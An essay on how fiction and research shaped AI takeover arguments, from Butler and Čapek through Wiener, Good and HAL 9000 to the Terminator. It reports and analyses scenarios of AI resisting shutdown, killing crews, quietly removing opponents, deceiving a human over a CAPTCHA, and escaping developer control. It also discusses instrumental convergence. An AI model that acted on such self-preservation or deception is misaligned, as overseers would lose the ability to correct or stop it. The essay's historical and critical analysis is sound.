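# How the history of AI risk arguments, from popular fiction to research, affects which scenarios are believed

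## Scenarios, arguments and the ways their history could matter

Research on AI risk is the study of whether and how artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. The possibility that has drawn most attention is *AI takeover*, in which AI systems seize control from humans. Writers of fiction had the idea long before sustained research began in the twenty-first century. The English writer Samuel Butler predicted in 1863 that machines would one day hold supremacy over the world, and killer robots have appeared in science fiction since the 1920s. *The Terminator* (1984) gave the idea its most famous name, Skynet, a military computer network that turns on humanity.

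People use the plot's fame both to dismiss the risk and to explain it. IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance after a White House meeting with technology leaders in September 2026. Vance said that many Americans who think about AI think of Skynet, with robots taking over the nuclear weapons and killing people, and "that's just not gonna happen". He used the film to distinguish the danger he dismissed from those he took seriously. He named hacking as the most obvious harmful use of current models and warned about developers who build carelessly.

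Two months earlier, in an interview in Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026), Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, called the idea that AI will end humanity "complete nonsense". He used the same words for the forecast that AI will destroy half of American jobs, and he called the future in such warnings "science fiction". People can imagine layoffs without having seen them in a film, so "science fiction" here means little more than "made up".

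On the Effective Altruism Forum, a writer who signs as skluug recommends the opposite. Skluug argues that AI threatening humanity is among the most common plots in popular culture, so nearly everyone already has a frame of reference for the risk, and people who worry about AI should build on it. It seems hard to deny that this frame exists. Neil Steinberg put the title question of his Chicago Sun-Times column, *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, to Google's chatbot Gemini. Gemini began by setting aside *The Terminator* and sudden nuclear strikes, and Steinberg replied that a nuclear strike was precisely what had first come to his mind. In *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own*, the columnist Michael Hiltzik (2026) also says that people once associated extinction by AI mainly with the Terminator films, although he traces the current alarm to real episodes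 in which AI systems escaped their developers' control and went hacking.

### Framing, scenario and argument

"Skynet" can mean a picture, a story or a claim, and much of the disagreement comes from people switching between these meanings. A *framing* is the image or story through which someone presents a risk. A *risk scenario* describes, step by step, how AI could cause a catastrophe. An *argument* is a set of premises and the conclusion they support.

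House fires illustrate the difference between a framing, a scenario and an argument. A poster of a family in front of a burning house is a framing. In one scenario, a frayed cable behind the fridge sparks at night, the curtain catches fire, and the smoke alarm has no battery. The argument for insurance is that houses contain many things that can start a fire and many that burn, and few owners could afford to rebuild. A homeowner who finds the poster tasteless and has checked the cable still has good reason to buy insurance.

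Vance denies one detailed scenario. Someone could agree with the whole remark and still expect AI takeover by another route.

The films and the research share a short argument, which skluug reduces to two premises: people may eventually create AI more powerful than they are, and that AI may not share their goals. The second premise usually refers to *misalignment*, in which an AI system pursues goals that its makers or users did not intend. A similar problem arises among people when a call centre pays its staff for each complaint they close, and they close complaints without solving them. The conclusion is that AI poses an *existential risk*, a risk of human extinction or of permanent loss of humanity's control over its future.

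Neither premise requires the machine to hate anyone. In *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers, Eden (2016) insists that the danger lies in indifference and gives the example of the sea mink, which hunters drove to extinction though no one set out to exterminate it.

The two premises may be, as skluug says, a "totally adequate high-level summary" of the case, but they leave a lot out. Both contain the word "may", so they support the conclusion that a catastrophe is possible, without giving it a probability or a date. To conclude that a catastrophe is likely, one must add that the AI would have enough access to the world to act on its goals, that those goals would differ from human ones in ways that matter, and that people would fail to notice and correct the difference in time.

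Sceptics dispute these premises. The computer scientist Yann LeCun argues that even a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than the best humans in practically every field, would have no desire to preserve itself unless someone programmed it to. Some researchers who called extinction "science fiction" in 2023 did so because they were confident that AI with general human abilities would not arrive soon. They were rejecting the first premise, at least for the near future, and the progress of AI can confirm or undermine that argument. Huang gave no such premise when he used the phrase, which makes his claim much harder to check.

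Mixing up the levels has hurt the debate in two ways. Eden complains that critics often attack film plots instead of researchers' hypotheses, and that some have even attributed those plots to authors who had taken pains to reject them. A good story can also frighten people much more than the evidence justifies. On American talk shows in 2024, the historian Yuval Noah Harari said that OpenAI's GPT-4, unable to solve a CAPTCHA, hired a human online to do it and falsely told the worker that it had a vision impairment. One studio audience gasped. Amanda Gefter, in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), points to the transcripts from the Alignment Research Center, which ran the experiment, and calls Harari's version "wildly misleading". The audience was reacting to how Harari told the story, which leaves open whether AI systems can manipulate people.

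### Status, perceived sophistication and boundary work

If framing can sway people independently of arguments, so can the people associated with an idea. *Status* is how highly a professional group regards a person or an idea. In a hospital meeting, people listen to a senior surgeon's hunch but might ignore the same hunch from a trainee.

*Perceived sophistication* is how clever, technical or nuanced a scenario sounds, whatever its probability. A patient may find a diagnosis with a Latin name more convincing than "a bad back", although the doctor knows no more in one case than in the other. With scenarios this can mislead in a quite definite way. Each further step makes a scenario sound better worked out, and no further step can make it more probable, since all the steps have to happen. Five steps that each have an 80% chance, given the ones before, all come off about 33% of the time. (A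 crude scenario can be improbable too, of course. It just gets less credit for detail.)

*Boundary work* is what researchers do to separate their field from what they regard as unscientific. The term comes from the sociologist Thomas Gieryn's *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science* (1983). He gives everyday examples, such as schools teaching chemistry but not alchemy, and the US National Science Foundation funding some physicists but no psychics. Philosophers had long looked for the feature that distinguishes science from other activities, but Gieryn asked what scientists gain by drawing the distinction. He concluded that they gain authority, careers, money and freedom from political interference.

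One of Gieryn's cases is John Tyndall, who lectured at the Royal Institution in Victorian London and wanted more public support for science. His rivals for that support were the clergy and practical mechanics. The clergy had so much authority over how people explained nature that the government responded to a cattle plague with public prayer, and many Britons believed that mechanics had developed steam engines and telegraphs without help from scientists. Tyndall emphasized different features of science against each rival. Gieryn observes that the same science can look empirical or theoretical, pure or applied, depending on whom its defenders want to keep out. A boundary drawn to exclude rivals can still be in the right place, as it was when chemists rejected alchemy.

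Both camps in the AI debate draw lines between serious and unserious people. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), a paper on how to assess risks in public, discusses critics who dismissed the concerns of the computer scientist Stuart Russell and his colleagues as "fearmongering narratives", in contrast to "serious discussion about actual risks". Those words draw the line before anyone has examined a premise. The paper replies that wrongly dismissing a catastrophe would do far more harm than wrongly worrying about one, so anyone who dismisses it needs an exceedingly strong case, however expert they are. This is sound as a rule about the burden of proof, but it doesn't make the catastrophe more probable. If people applied it without any threshold of plausibility, they would have to consider every sufficiently terrible story.

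On the worried side, Eden titles one conclusion "Pulp 'singularities' are not scientific hypotheses" ("singularity" is a name for the upheaval that superintelligence would bring) and assures policymakers that experts disagree over scenarios "far subtler and more complex" than a robot uprising. The distinction may well be correct. It also makes Eden and his colleagues look respectable by separating them from pulp fiction, and it presents the subtlety of their scenarios as a reason to take them seriously, though a policymaker would presumably rather know which scenario is likelier.

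### Three ways the history could matter

The history of a scenario could be evidence about whether a claim is true. Suppose there is a rumour that a bridge is unsafe. The rumour deserves some weight if it began with an engineer who saw cracks, but none if it began with a disaster film. The bridge may be unsafe even if the rumour came from a film, and we would learn more from an inspection than from any amount of research into the rumour. Philosophers call reasoning that a belief deserves less (or more) trust because of how people came to hold it a *genealogical argument*.

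In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic, and his former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI wipes out humanity within a decade at more than 10%. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball is dismayed that journalists hardly asked where such claims come from. He argues that the AI industry has profited from a long cultural history of stories about intelligent machines, and that the real answer to its claims should address their framing, not the probabilities. skluug draws the opposite inference, that people write stories about AI turning on humanity because AI might in fact do so.

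To decide between them, one would need to know whether people formed the belief in response to something that would have been different if the belief were false, as the engineer did with the cracks. That could be an experimental result or a prediction recorded before the outcome. A researcher who changed their mind after seeing a result is better evidence than one who grew up with the films and never changed their mind. Ball's history helps explain why audiences were ready to be alarmed, but it does not make either premise more or less likely to be true.

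History could also have determined which scenarios anyone worked out at all. The two premises are consistent with many scenarios. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a research agenda, describes one in which no machine rebels, but automated companies outcompete human institutions until the economy can sustain itself without people, leaving them with no bargaining power. If films had steered researchers' imagination, we would expect early, detailed work on a single rebellious machine and later, thinner work on less dramatic scenarios, regardless of how probable each was.

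Publication dates, citations, borrowed details and authors' accounts of what they had read would all bear on this. Dates alone are weak evidence, since researchers may have started with the rebellious machine simply because one agent is easier to reason about than a whole economy. Stronger evidence would be a scenario that was about as plausible as takeover but had no famous story behind it and went unstudied for decades. Such an influence would mislead people about the form a disaster might take, and so about what to guard against, but it would not affect the two premises.

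A scenario's history can also affect its reputation, and therefore who will discuss it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* lists "association with science fiction" among the things that could spoil discussion of existential risk, along with false alarms and party politics. If planning for safety reminds people of exciting films, they may take it less seriously than its importance warrants. The agenda draws on research about climate science, in which some researchers argued that scientists may understate their risk estimates to avoid seeming alarmist, and others that concern for reputation can affect which problems scientists take up. If the second finding also holds for AI, reputation affects which scenarios researchers develop. But this is an analogy, and the agenda offers no measurements of AI researchers and suggests that social scientists study the question.

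Reputation can also help an idea. The philosopher Toby Ord, whom skluug quotes, recalls that political support for asteroid defence formed around the time of *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon*, two films about objects heading for Earth. A real comet had recently struck Jupiter, so it is unclear how much the films contributed. Personal standing can have a similar effect. When Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC's *Newsnight* that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable", the presenter, by Ball's account, could only answer "Wow. Oh my god."

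The research agenda suggests watching whether AI researchers feel comfortable stating their views honestly, to each other and to the public, and whether public and expert opinion agree. A sharper test would compare what researchers write in an anonymous survey with the public statements they sign. One could also give two groups of readers an identical scenario, mention *The Terminator* to only one group, and ask both how probable the scenario is. Another experiment could keep the text fixed and vary how eminent the supposed author is. Since nothing else would change, any difference in the answers would have to come from the framing or the author's status.

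Much of the evidence on status falls well short of this because it is personal testimony, often about other people's motives. skluug suggests, openly as a guess, that advocates disown the film because they are afraid of sounding crazy. Ball thinks that the technology companies have come to believe their own myth of special genius. Researchers' reports about themselves are better evidence, but the published accounts will tend to overstate the mockery, because people who felt mocked at a seminar have more reason to write about it than people who spoke freely and met with polite interest. Accusations of hidden motives are also easy to turn on the accuser. Huang suggested to Axios that some companies talk about safety in the hope of regulations that favour them, but his own company sells chips and might lose sales under those regulations.

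## Machine takeover from Samuel Butler to HAL 9000

Samuel Butler took his idea of machine takeover from biology. He read Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* as a young sheep farmer in New Zealand. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century thought about machines and evolution, recounts that in late 1862 Butler published an anonymous dialogue between a defender and a critic of Darwin's theory. In June 1863, under the name Cellarius, he applied the theory to clocks and steam engines.

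Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, in the Christchurch newspaper The Press, treats machines as a new kingdom of life, all descended from the lever. In Butler's account, machines evolve because people keep and improve the ones that serve them best, much as animals evolve by natural selection. The machines therefore grow more capable and people come to need them more, until the machines hold "the real supremacy over the world".

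Butler's letter expects machines to rule people without killing them. People would live under the machines as horses and dogs live under people, probably more comfortably than before, because the machines would need someone to feed them, mend them and help them reproduce. He notes that this protection would lapse if machines learned to reproduce unaided, and that factories already used machinery to make machinery. He ends by calling for the destruction of every machine, and argues that if people find this impossible, they are already slaves. His worry reflected an industrial society that had just read Darwin, where men spent their lives tending engines and nothing in the new biology guaranteed that humans would stay dominant.

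In the novel *Erewhon* (1872), Butler gave the argument to a professor in an imaginary country, whose people fight a civil war over machinery and ban every machine less than 271 years old. The professor adds that it is no comfort that machines have little consciousness now, since a mollusc has little too. It is hard to tell how far Butler believed any of this. Another thinker in the novel holds that machines are merely extra limbs, a view Butler had already tried out in "Lucubratio Ebria", a newspaper article collected in *Canterbury Pieces* (1914). In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he described the machine chapters as an example of the "specious misuse of analogy". The first famous scenario of machine takeover was thus partly a joke, though scientists later cited it as a prediction.

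### The robots' revolt

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920) added a violent uprising to the machine takeover story. A company called Rossum's Universal Robots manufactures artificial workers of flesh and blood and sells them worldwide. ("Robot" comes from the Czech *robota*, forced labour.) The general manager wants to free people from work, but governments use robots as soldiers, and people with nothing left to do stop having children. A visitor called Helena, who pities the robots, persuades one of the company's scientists to make them more like people. Some of the altered robots come to resent taking orders from less capable humans. They organize, declare humanity their enemy in a manifesto, and kill everyone except one builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

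The robots' hatred therefore results from a well-meant act. The robots also need people as much as Butler's machines do, because Helena has burned the only instructions for making more robots. They learn this only after the massacre, too late for their dependence to protect people.

Čapek wrote *R.U.R.* just after the First World War and the Russian Revolution, and his robots resemble both conscripts and an industrial working class. In London's *Saturday Review* in 1923, he called the play partly a comedy of science, in which a product of the human brain escapes human control, and said that each side was right in its own way.

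Isaac Asimov, who began writing robot stories as a student in 1939, had read too many imitations of this plot. He objected to the moral he saw in them, that some knowledge is forbidden and its discoverers deserve punishment. He argued that engineers would build safeguards into robots, just as they put hilts on knives and insulation on wires. His own safeguards, the Three Laws of Robotics, appeared in full in "Runaround" (1942). Under these laws, a robot may not harm a human or, through inaction, let one come to harm. It must obey orders unless they conflict with the first law, and protect itself unless doing so conflicts with either of the first two.

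Asimov's robots don't hate people, but he wrote many stories about what could still go wrong. In "Runaround", a robot circles a pool of selenium at the distance where a casually worded order balances its drive to protect itself. In "Little Lost Robot" (1947), an irritated man tells a robot to get lost, and it hides among dozens of identical ones. In "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), the machines that run the world economy take over while obeying their safeguards. They conclude that humanity would suffer without them, so they quietly ruin the careers of people who want to get rid of them. They protect themselves because they need to keep working to carry out the task people gave them. Decades later, researchers made this reasoning central to arguments about AI risk.

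### Turing, Wiener and the literal-minded machine

The mathematician Alan Turing, who had helped lay the foundations of computing, brought Butler into the scientific discussion with a BBC radio talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951). He argued that machines could learn from experience. Because they would not die and could improve their thinking by talking to each other, they would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" (quoted in Muehlhauser, 2012). Turing concluded that we should expect the machines to take control at some stage, as in Butler's *Erewhon*.

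Butler's novel gave Turing a picture of machines taking control. Turing expected machines to become more intelligent than people because they learn and don't die, which has little to do with Butler's analogy. But he gave no reason why the more intelligent party should end up in charge, or should want to, and clever people often work for less clever employers. He relied on the novel for this step, and much of the later research on AI takeover tries to supply an argument instead.

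Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, came closer to doing so. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued against people who dismissed Butler's predictions by saying that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put in. His counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program that adjusted its strategy by reviewing past games. After ten to twenty hours of play and training, it could beat the person who had programmed it.

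Wiener then argued that being able to switch a machine off is not enough. A patient with locomotor ataxia has sound muscles but cannot stand, because the body sends no information about its own position. Similarly, people who understand a fast machine's actions only after it has finished "may not know, until too late, when to turn it off". The outcome then depends on the machine's instructions. A machine that learns to wage nuclear war would have to train on war games, because humanity would not survive enough real wars to train it. If the rules for winning the game do not match what a country wants, the machine may win by those rules while destroying the country.

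Wiener framed his argument with tales of magic. In Goethe's tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy orders an enchanted broom to fetch water, and it nearly drowns him. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and receives exactly that sum as compensation from a factory whose machinery has killed his son. The argument works equally well without magic. In Wiener's own example, a bottle factory follows instructions to maximize production and bankrupts its owner by making bottles that nobody will buy. The instructions leave out something the owner cares about, and six months go by before the owner learns that production should have stopped. Wiener's advice was to check, before starting a machine that nobody can interrupt in time, that its purpose is "the purpose which we really desire".

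Wiener also compared machines to slaves, as Čapek had, but his machines had no grievance. He wrote that slavery is bad because it is cruel, but that it is also self-contradictory, since masters want slaves to be both intelligent and subservient, and no slave can be completely both. He gave the example of a clever Greek slave who came to dominate a less intelligent Roman master.

*Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) connects Wiener's article with two anxieties of the period, automation and accidental nuclear war. The number of general-purpose digital computers from American manufacturers rose from seven in 1951 to 7,500 ten years later. A president could recall bombers for two or three hours after sending them, but nobody could recall a missile. Residents of Pomona, California, whose automatic garage doors flew open during nearby missile tests, wondered whether opening the doors might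 launch the missiles. In 1961 Felicia Lamport published a rhyme in *Harper's* about thinking machines that would "make mincemeat of Wieners". U.S. News & World Report's *Machines Smarter Than Men* introduced an interview with Wiener by asking whether all this was just science fiction. He answered that there was definitely a danger of computers getting the upper hand unless people took a realistic attitude, and he attributed the danger to "intellectual laziness".

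### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a checkers program of this kind, published a refutation in *Science* that September. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that a machine has no will and puts out only what someone has put in, except when it malfunctions. Any intentions it seems to have are either the programmer's or "subsidiary intentions" that follow from them under the programmer's rules. Samuel thought that anyone who believed otherwise must either believe in magic or consider human will an illusion too.

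This reply works well against *R.U.R.* but poorly against the bottle factory. Wiener did say that learning machines escape their makers' complete control, and Samuel could fairly ask what "escape" means for a program that follows its rules exactly. But the factory also follows its rules exactly, and the glut of bottles comes from the kind of subsidiary intention Samuel describes. If such intentions can surprise the person who wrote the rules, as the checkers program's tactics could, then tracing them back to that person afterwards does not prevent the damage.

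Samuel never changed his mind. In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, drafted for the mathematician P. R. Masani, Samuel (1981) wrote of Wiener's "almost paranoid obsession with the dangers of automation" and accused those who shared his view of "flaying the computer for man's failings". Two decades of evidence supported Samuel, since computers had done a great deal of good and no disaster had occurred. But he also conceded that hardware had improved far beyond what Wiener thought possible in 1952, when Wiener still took comfort in the computer's inferiority to the brain. This weakens Samuel's case, because Wiener's worry grows with the speed and ability of the machines, and the harmlessness of computers up to 1981 is little evidence that much more capable ones would be safe. Calling Wiener's argument magic, and later nearly paranoid, was also boundary work of the kind Gieryn described,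 because it put Wiener outside sober engineering even though the two men largely agreed that the fault would lie with people.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good worked with Turing on German codes at Bletchley Park, where they also talked about intelligent machines. Muehlhauser records that in 1959 Good described how a capable enough machine could design a better one and so set off an "explosion". Good added that the result might be utopia or the extermination of humanity, depending on how the machines handled it.

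In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) outlined a sequence that begins with building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, one could probably match a human baby, and for a little more, the baby Newton. The next step would be to educate the machine, teach it how it is built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. He guessed that all this would happen by 1978.

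The essay is playful. Good wants a single "oracle" under the United Nations and supposes that an American and a Russian machine would settle their differences by merging. He suggests that people will follow the machines' advice if it is sensible and comes in "impressive status-acquiring boxes". He also makes two serious points about the debate so far. He calls the saying that a computer only does what its programmers tell it to do a cliché that was wearing thin, now that computers played draughts and proved theorems, and he cites Samuel's own paper on checkers as an example. He also treats self-preservation as a practical obstacle to the explosion, because a selfish machine might not want to design its replacement. His solution is to let the machine improve itself instead, which gives it more power over itself.

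The famous version came three years later in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human in all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good concluded that such a machine could design better machines and that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. "Unquestionably" is too strong, because the argument shows that the machine could improve on itself, but an explosion also requires that the improvements not shrink too quickly. If each redesign added half as much as the one before, the total gain would never exceed twice the first gain.

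Good wrote that people would never have to invent anything again after this machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He added that people seldom make this point outside science fiction, and that it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously (flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* quotes the full paragraph). Elsewhere in the paper he admitted that his remarks might seem fanciful, but said that to him they were real and urgent.

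So Good credited fiction with keeping open a question that his colleagues neglected, but he didn't offer it as evidence, and his own confidence had other sources. According to Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, Good was prompted to write by studying artificial neural networks, including the Perceptron, an early learning machine that IBM had asked him to evaluate. By the standard that a belief deserves more trust if it responds to something that could have turned out otherwise, both Good and Wiener do fairly well, because they had watched machines learn. But their observations support the claim that machines can surpass their makers, and are much weaker evidence about whether people would lose control.

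Good opened his 1965 paper by saying that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a 1998 autobiographical note, which Barrat obtained from Good's assistant, he suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. He still held to his argument for an intelligence explosion, but he had lost confidence in the people who would build the machine.

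### HAL 9000

Stanley Kubrick drew on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn for *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) and consulted scientists for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). The Guardian's *Irving John "Jack" Good* reports that Kubrick called on Good while making the second film. Virginia Tech's *In Memoriam* (2009) says Good went briefly to Hollywood in 1967 to advise him, although Kubrick shot the film in England. What Good told him is unclear.

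Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave more detail in filmed interviews with Web of Stories. In *Advising Stanley Kubrick on 2001*, he recalls doubting that talking computers would understand much of what they said. In another part of the interviews, he says Kubrick would not tell him the plot, so he knew little about HAL except that the film would have an intelligent machine. His visible contribution was a sketch of the mechanical hands on the space pod, and he says he was involved for about three days.

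According to the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good*, Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the novel alongside the screenplay, used Good's and Minsky's names to explain how HAL can think. In the novel, the two men show in the 1980s how neural networks can grow automatically under a learning program. The advisers therefore lent some scientific authority to HAL's intelligence, but that authority should not be extended to HAL's crimes. Minsky, at least, had no part in the idea that such a machine would kill.

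The plot of *2001* is odder than the summary in the BBVA Foundation's *'2001' and artificial intelligence* (2018), which says that HAL "rebelled against the human crew". HAL runs a spaceship and says that no computer of its series has ever made a mistake. It predicts the failure of an antenna part, but the astronauts Bowman and Poole find nothing wrong with it. They shut themselves in a pod to discuss disconnecting HAL, which reads their lips through the window. HAL then kills Poole and three hibernating crew members and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship, saying that the mission is too important for him to jeopardize. After Bowman disconnects HAL, a recorded briefing reveals that HAL alone had known the purpose of the voyage.

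The film never explains why HAL made its original error. Kubrick told the interviewer Joseph Gelmis that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence of its own fallibility. The cause in Clarke's novel is more mechanical. HAL's makers built it to process information without distortion or concealment, then ordered it to conceal the mission's purpose from the crew. This conflict gives HAL something like a neurosis, which leads it to make mistakes. HAL has never slept and does not know that one can wake up again, so when the crew threaten to disconnect it, it takes this for death and acts "without rancor—but without pity".

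In Clarke's novel, HAL's masters give it two conflicting instructions, as in Asimov's stories, and do not foresee what their orders imply, as in Wiener's warnings. Kubrick's film depends on HAL's wounded pride. It fits Arthur Samuel's complaint better because it gives a machine a human weakness without explaining where that weakness came from. In both versions, HAL starts killing when people decide to switch it off.

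### What later researchers kept

Researchers adopted Good's idea of a self-improving machine almost unchanged, usually quoting his 1965 paragraph. Barrat points out that writers who quote it tend to drop the proviso about control and the opening sentence about survival, which makes Good's view seem simpler than it was.

The idea of a machine that obeys too literally also survived, perhaps partly because people rediscovered it. The LessWrong forum post *Norbert Wiener's Paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"* describes a striking overlap between the 1960 article and what people on the forum had been discussing. That reaction suggests that at least some of them had reached Wiener's conclusions without reading him. If so, that is modest evidence for the idea, though anyone who knows the tale of the genie has already met a version of it.

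Researchers who wrote about resistance to shutdown kept HAL's behaviour but gave it a different motive. Wiener had worried only that people would turn the machine off too late. Later writers argued that a machine with almost any goal would have reason to keep itself running, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off. This is part of what they call *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. A machine could reason this way without HAL's fear of death or its pride, as Asimov's fictional economic machines had already done in 1950.

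Researchers rejected the scenario in which oppressed machines revolt. The Singularity Institute, an early organization for research on AI risk, called it "the stuff of science fiction" to imagine AIs spontaneously developing a primate's resentment of low status. It still took seriously a conflict without malice, in which an AI could find other uses for scarce resources that humans need. Its reasoning about resentment is plausible, because the emotion evolved in animals that live in hierarchies and engineers don't have to copy it.

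As a description of science fiction, though, the remark was decades out of date. Asimov had dropped the resentful robot in the 1940s, and Clarke's HAL kills without resentment. Even Čapek's robots become resentful only after a scientist makes them more human. The argument that machines would not be resentful therefore works best for machines that are not modelled on people, but Good expected that the first ultraintelligent machine would probably be made in our own image.

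## The Terminator and the dispute over comparing AI risk to it

*The Terminator* began with a dream that the director James Cameron had in 1982, while he was ill with a fever in Rome during the release of his first film, *Piranha II*. He dreamed of a metal torso that held kitchen knives and dragged itself out of an explosion. He set out to write a slasher film modeled on John Carpenter's low-budget *Halloween*, and sold the rights to the producer Gale Anne Hurd for one dollar on condition that he direct. The film cost $6.4 million and earned about $78 million.

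Most of The Terminator is a chase. Arnold Schwarzenegger plays a cyborg that arrives from 2029 to murder Sarah Connor, a waitress, before she can give birth to the man who will lead the human resistance against the machines. Skynet, the computer that sent the cyborg, never appears on screen. The dream that inspired James Cameron's film contained a killer but no computer network, so he presumably added Skynet to explain where the killer came from.

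In *The Terminator*, Kyle Reese, a soldier from the future, explains that people trusted Skynet, a new network of defence computers, to run everything. It became intelligent, saw all people as a threat, "not just the ones on the other side", and decided in a microsecond to exterminate them.

The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), tells the story a little differently. The US military puts Skynet in charge of strategic defence in August 1997, and Skynet learns very quickly. When it becomes self-aware three and a half weeks later, its operators panic and try to shut it down. Skynet fires its missiles at Russia because it knows the Russian counterattack will kill its enemies in America.

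In Slow Boring's *The case for Terminator analogies*, journalist Matthew Yglesias contrasts Skynet's reasons for seeing humans as a threat in the first two Terminator films. In the first, Skynet concludes on its own that all humans are a threat, whereas in the second, humans really are a threat because they have decided to kill it.

### The missing hatred

Several people who worry about AI remember the plot differently. In March 2021 Yglesias interviewed the journalist Kelsey Piper on the podcast *The Weeds* and asked whether AI risk was like *Terminator 2*. Piper said it wasn't, describing a plot in which "the robots develop a deep loathing for humanity". In a 2018 conversation with the AI risk researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, the podcaster Sam Harris dismissed "the Terminator scenario" as a cartoon fear of machines that spontaneously turn malicious. Yudkowsky agreed that nobody sensible on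 his side expected computer chips to break the laws of physics and acquire a desire to be nasty.

skluug, who quotes both conversations, points out that Skynet has no such hatred. In both films it acts to protect itself, and Schwarzenegger's killer shows no emotion at all. skluug suspects that people are thinking of *The Matrix*, in which a machine gives an impassioned speech comparing humanity to a plague. Dylan Matthews, who repudiated the comparison in an article for Vox, misremembered the plot in another way. By skluug's account, he had people building Skynet deliberately to slaughter other people.

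skluug is right about the hatred, but goes a little beyond the script in calling the plot a case of instrumental convergence. A machine that fits that description protects itself for the sake of some other goal, and neither film makes clear what else Skynet wants. Yglesias fills the gap by supposing that someone had given Skynet an instruction to eliminate threats, which Reese never mentions. A viewer could just as well conclude that Skynet is afraid of dying, as HAL is in Clarke's novel. *Terminator 2* also has the crisis begin when Skynet becomes self-aware. Neither of skluug's two premises, about the power of AI and its goals, depends on awareness.

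This matters because some critics reject the motive that the films do show. Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator* cites Skynet and HAL as examples of a science fiction rule that a sufficiently intelligent computer will do whatever it must to survive. The essay argues against this rule on the grounds that animals have a survival instinct because they evolved, while AI systems did not evolve. It adds that dominance seems to depend more on testosterone than on intelligence, since male elephants and orangutans fight for it and females generally do not.

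This is a good reply to the worry about an AI that, like Skynet, fears death. It doesn't answer the argument from instrumental convergence, which starts from the assumption that an AI has a goal and doesn't require instincts. The essay already accepts that starting assumption, because it grants that intelligence can serve "whatever goals we set for it".

### The picture above the article

Researchers have sometimes invited the association with films. In 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell wrote an article for the British newspaper The Independent. To get readers' attention, they used *Transcendence*, a film then in cinemas, in which Johnny Depp plays an AI researcher whose mind lives on in a computer. They wrote that it was tempting to dismiss highly intelligent machines as mere science fiction, and that doing so might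 be the worst mistake in history. They didn't draw on the film's plot, but imagined machines that would outsmart financial markets and manipulate human leaders.

Tegmark also helped to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI and other large risks. "Every article that came out about our work had a Terminator in it," Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures programme, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI*. Yudkowsky made the same complaint to Harris, and joked that journalists had annoyed all sides by using the film. The institute now sponsors fiction, including a contest for television scripts about fair uses of AI. One winner is about a murder that shakes a town where AI serves everyone equally.

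In 2023, after prominent researchers signed a statement on the risk of extinction from AI, a British television presenter told one of them that he had no experience of the subject and thought of the Terminator, Skynet and "films that I've seen". The BBC's *AI threats* reports the exchange and pairs each danger listed by the statement's organisers with a film. The organisers themselves had used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate people becoming helplessly dependent on machines.

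The BBC article corrects the popular misunderstanding that the villain of *The Terminator* is Schwarzenegger's robot rather than Skynet. It uses the film to illustrate AI weapons, and *2001* to illustrate AI systems with unintended goals. Yet in its own summary, Skynet's makers built it to protect humanity and it outgrew its programming, which sounds much more like the danger the article illustrates with *2001*.

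Drezner argues in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts* that people draw on films partly because of the availability heuristic, the habit of judging by whatever examples come to mind most easily. History offers few examples of the world nearly ending, and even fewer in which a new technology was to blame, so both experts and the public borrow from fiction. Drezner is surprised that they don't do it more often.

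Frightening stories also attract readers. According to Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic*, the Guardian journalist Steve Rose reported in mid-2023 that an article on AI's worst-case scenarios had drawn five times as many readers as one on its best-case scenarios.

The evidence is mixed on whether the press usually illustrates AI with the Terminator, as critics complain. *The effect of direct and extended contact on attitudes towards social robots* also says that the popular press typically illustrates AI with threatening robots such as those in the films. But in *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images published in six German newspapers and magazines in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release, and found that people, not robots, dominated. They also cite an earlier count in which people appeared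 in 72% of the New York Times's AI images and 85% of China Daily's. An automated analysis of articles from another website, however, found that robots were the most common type of image.

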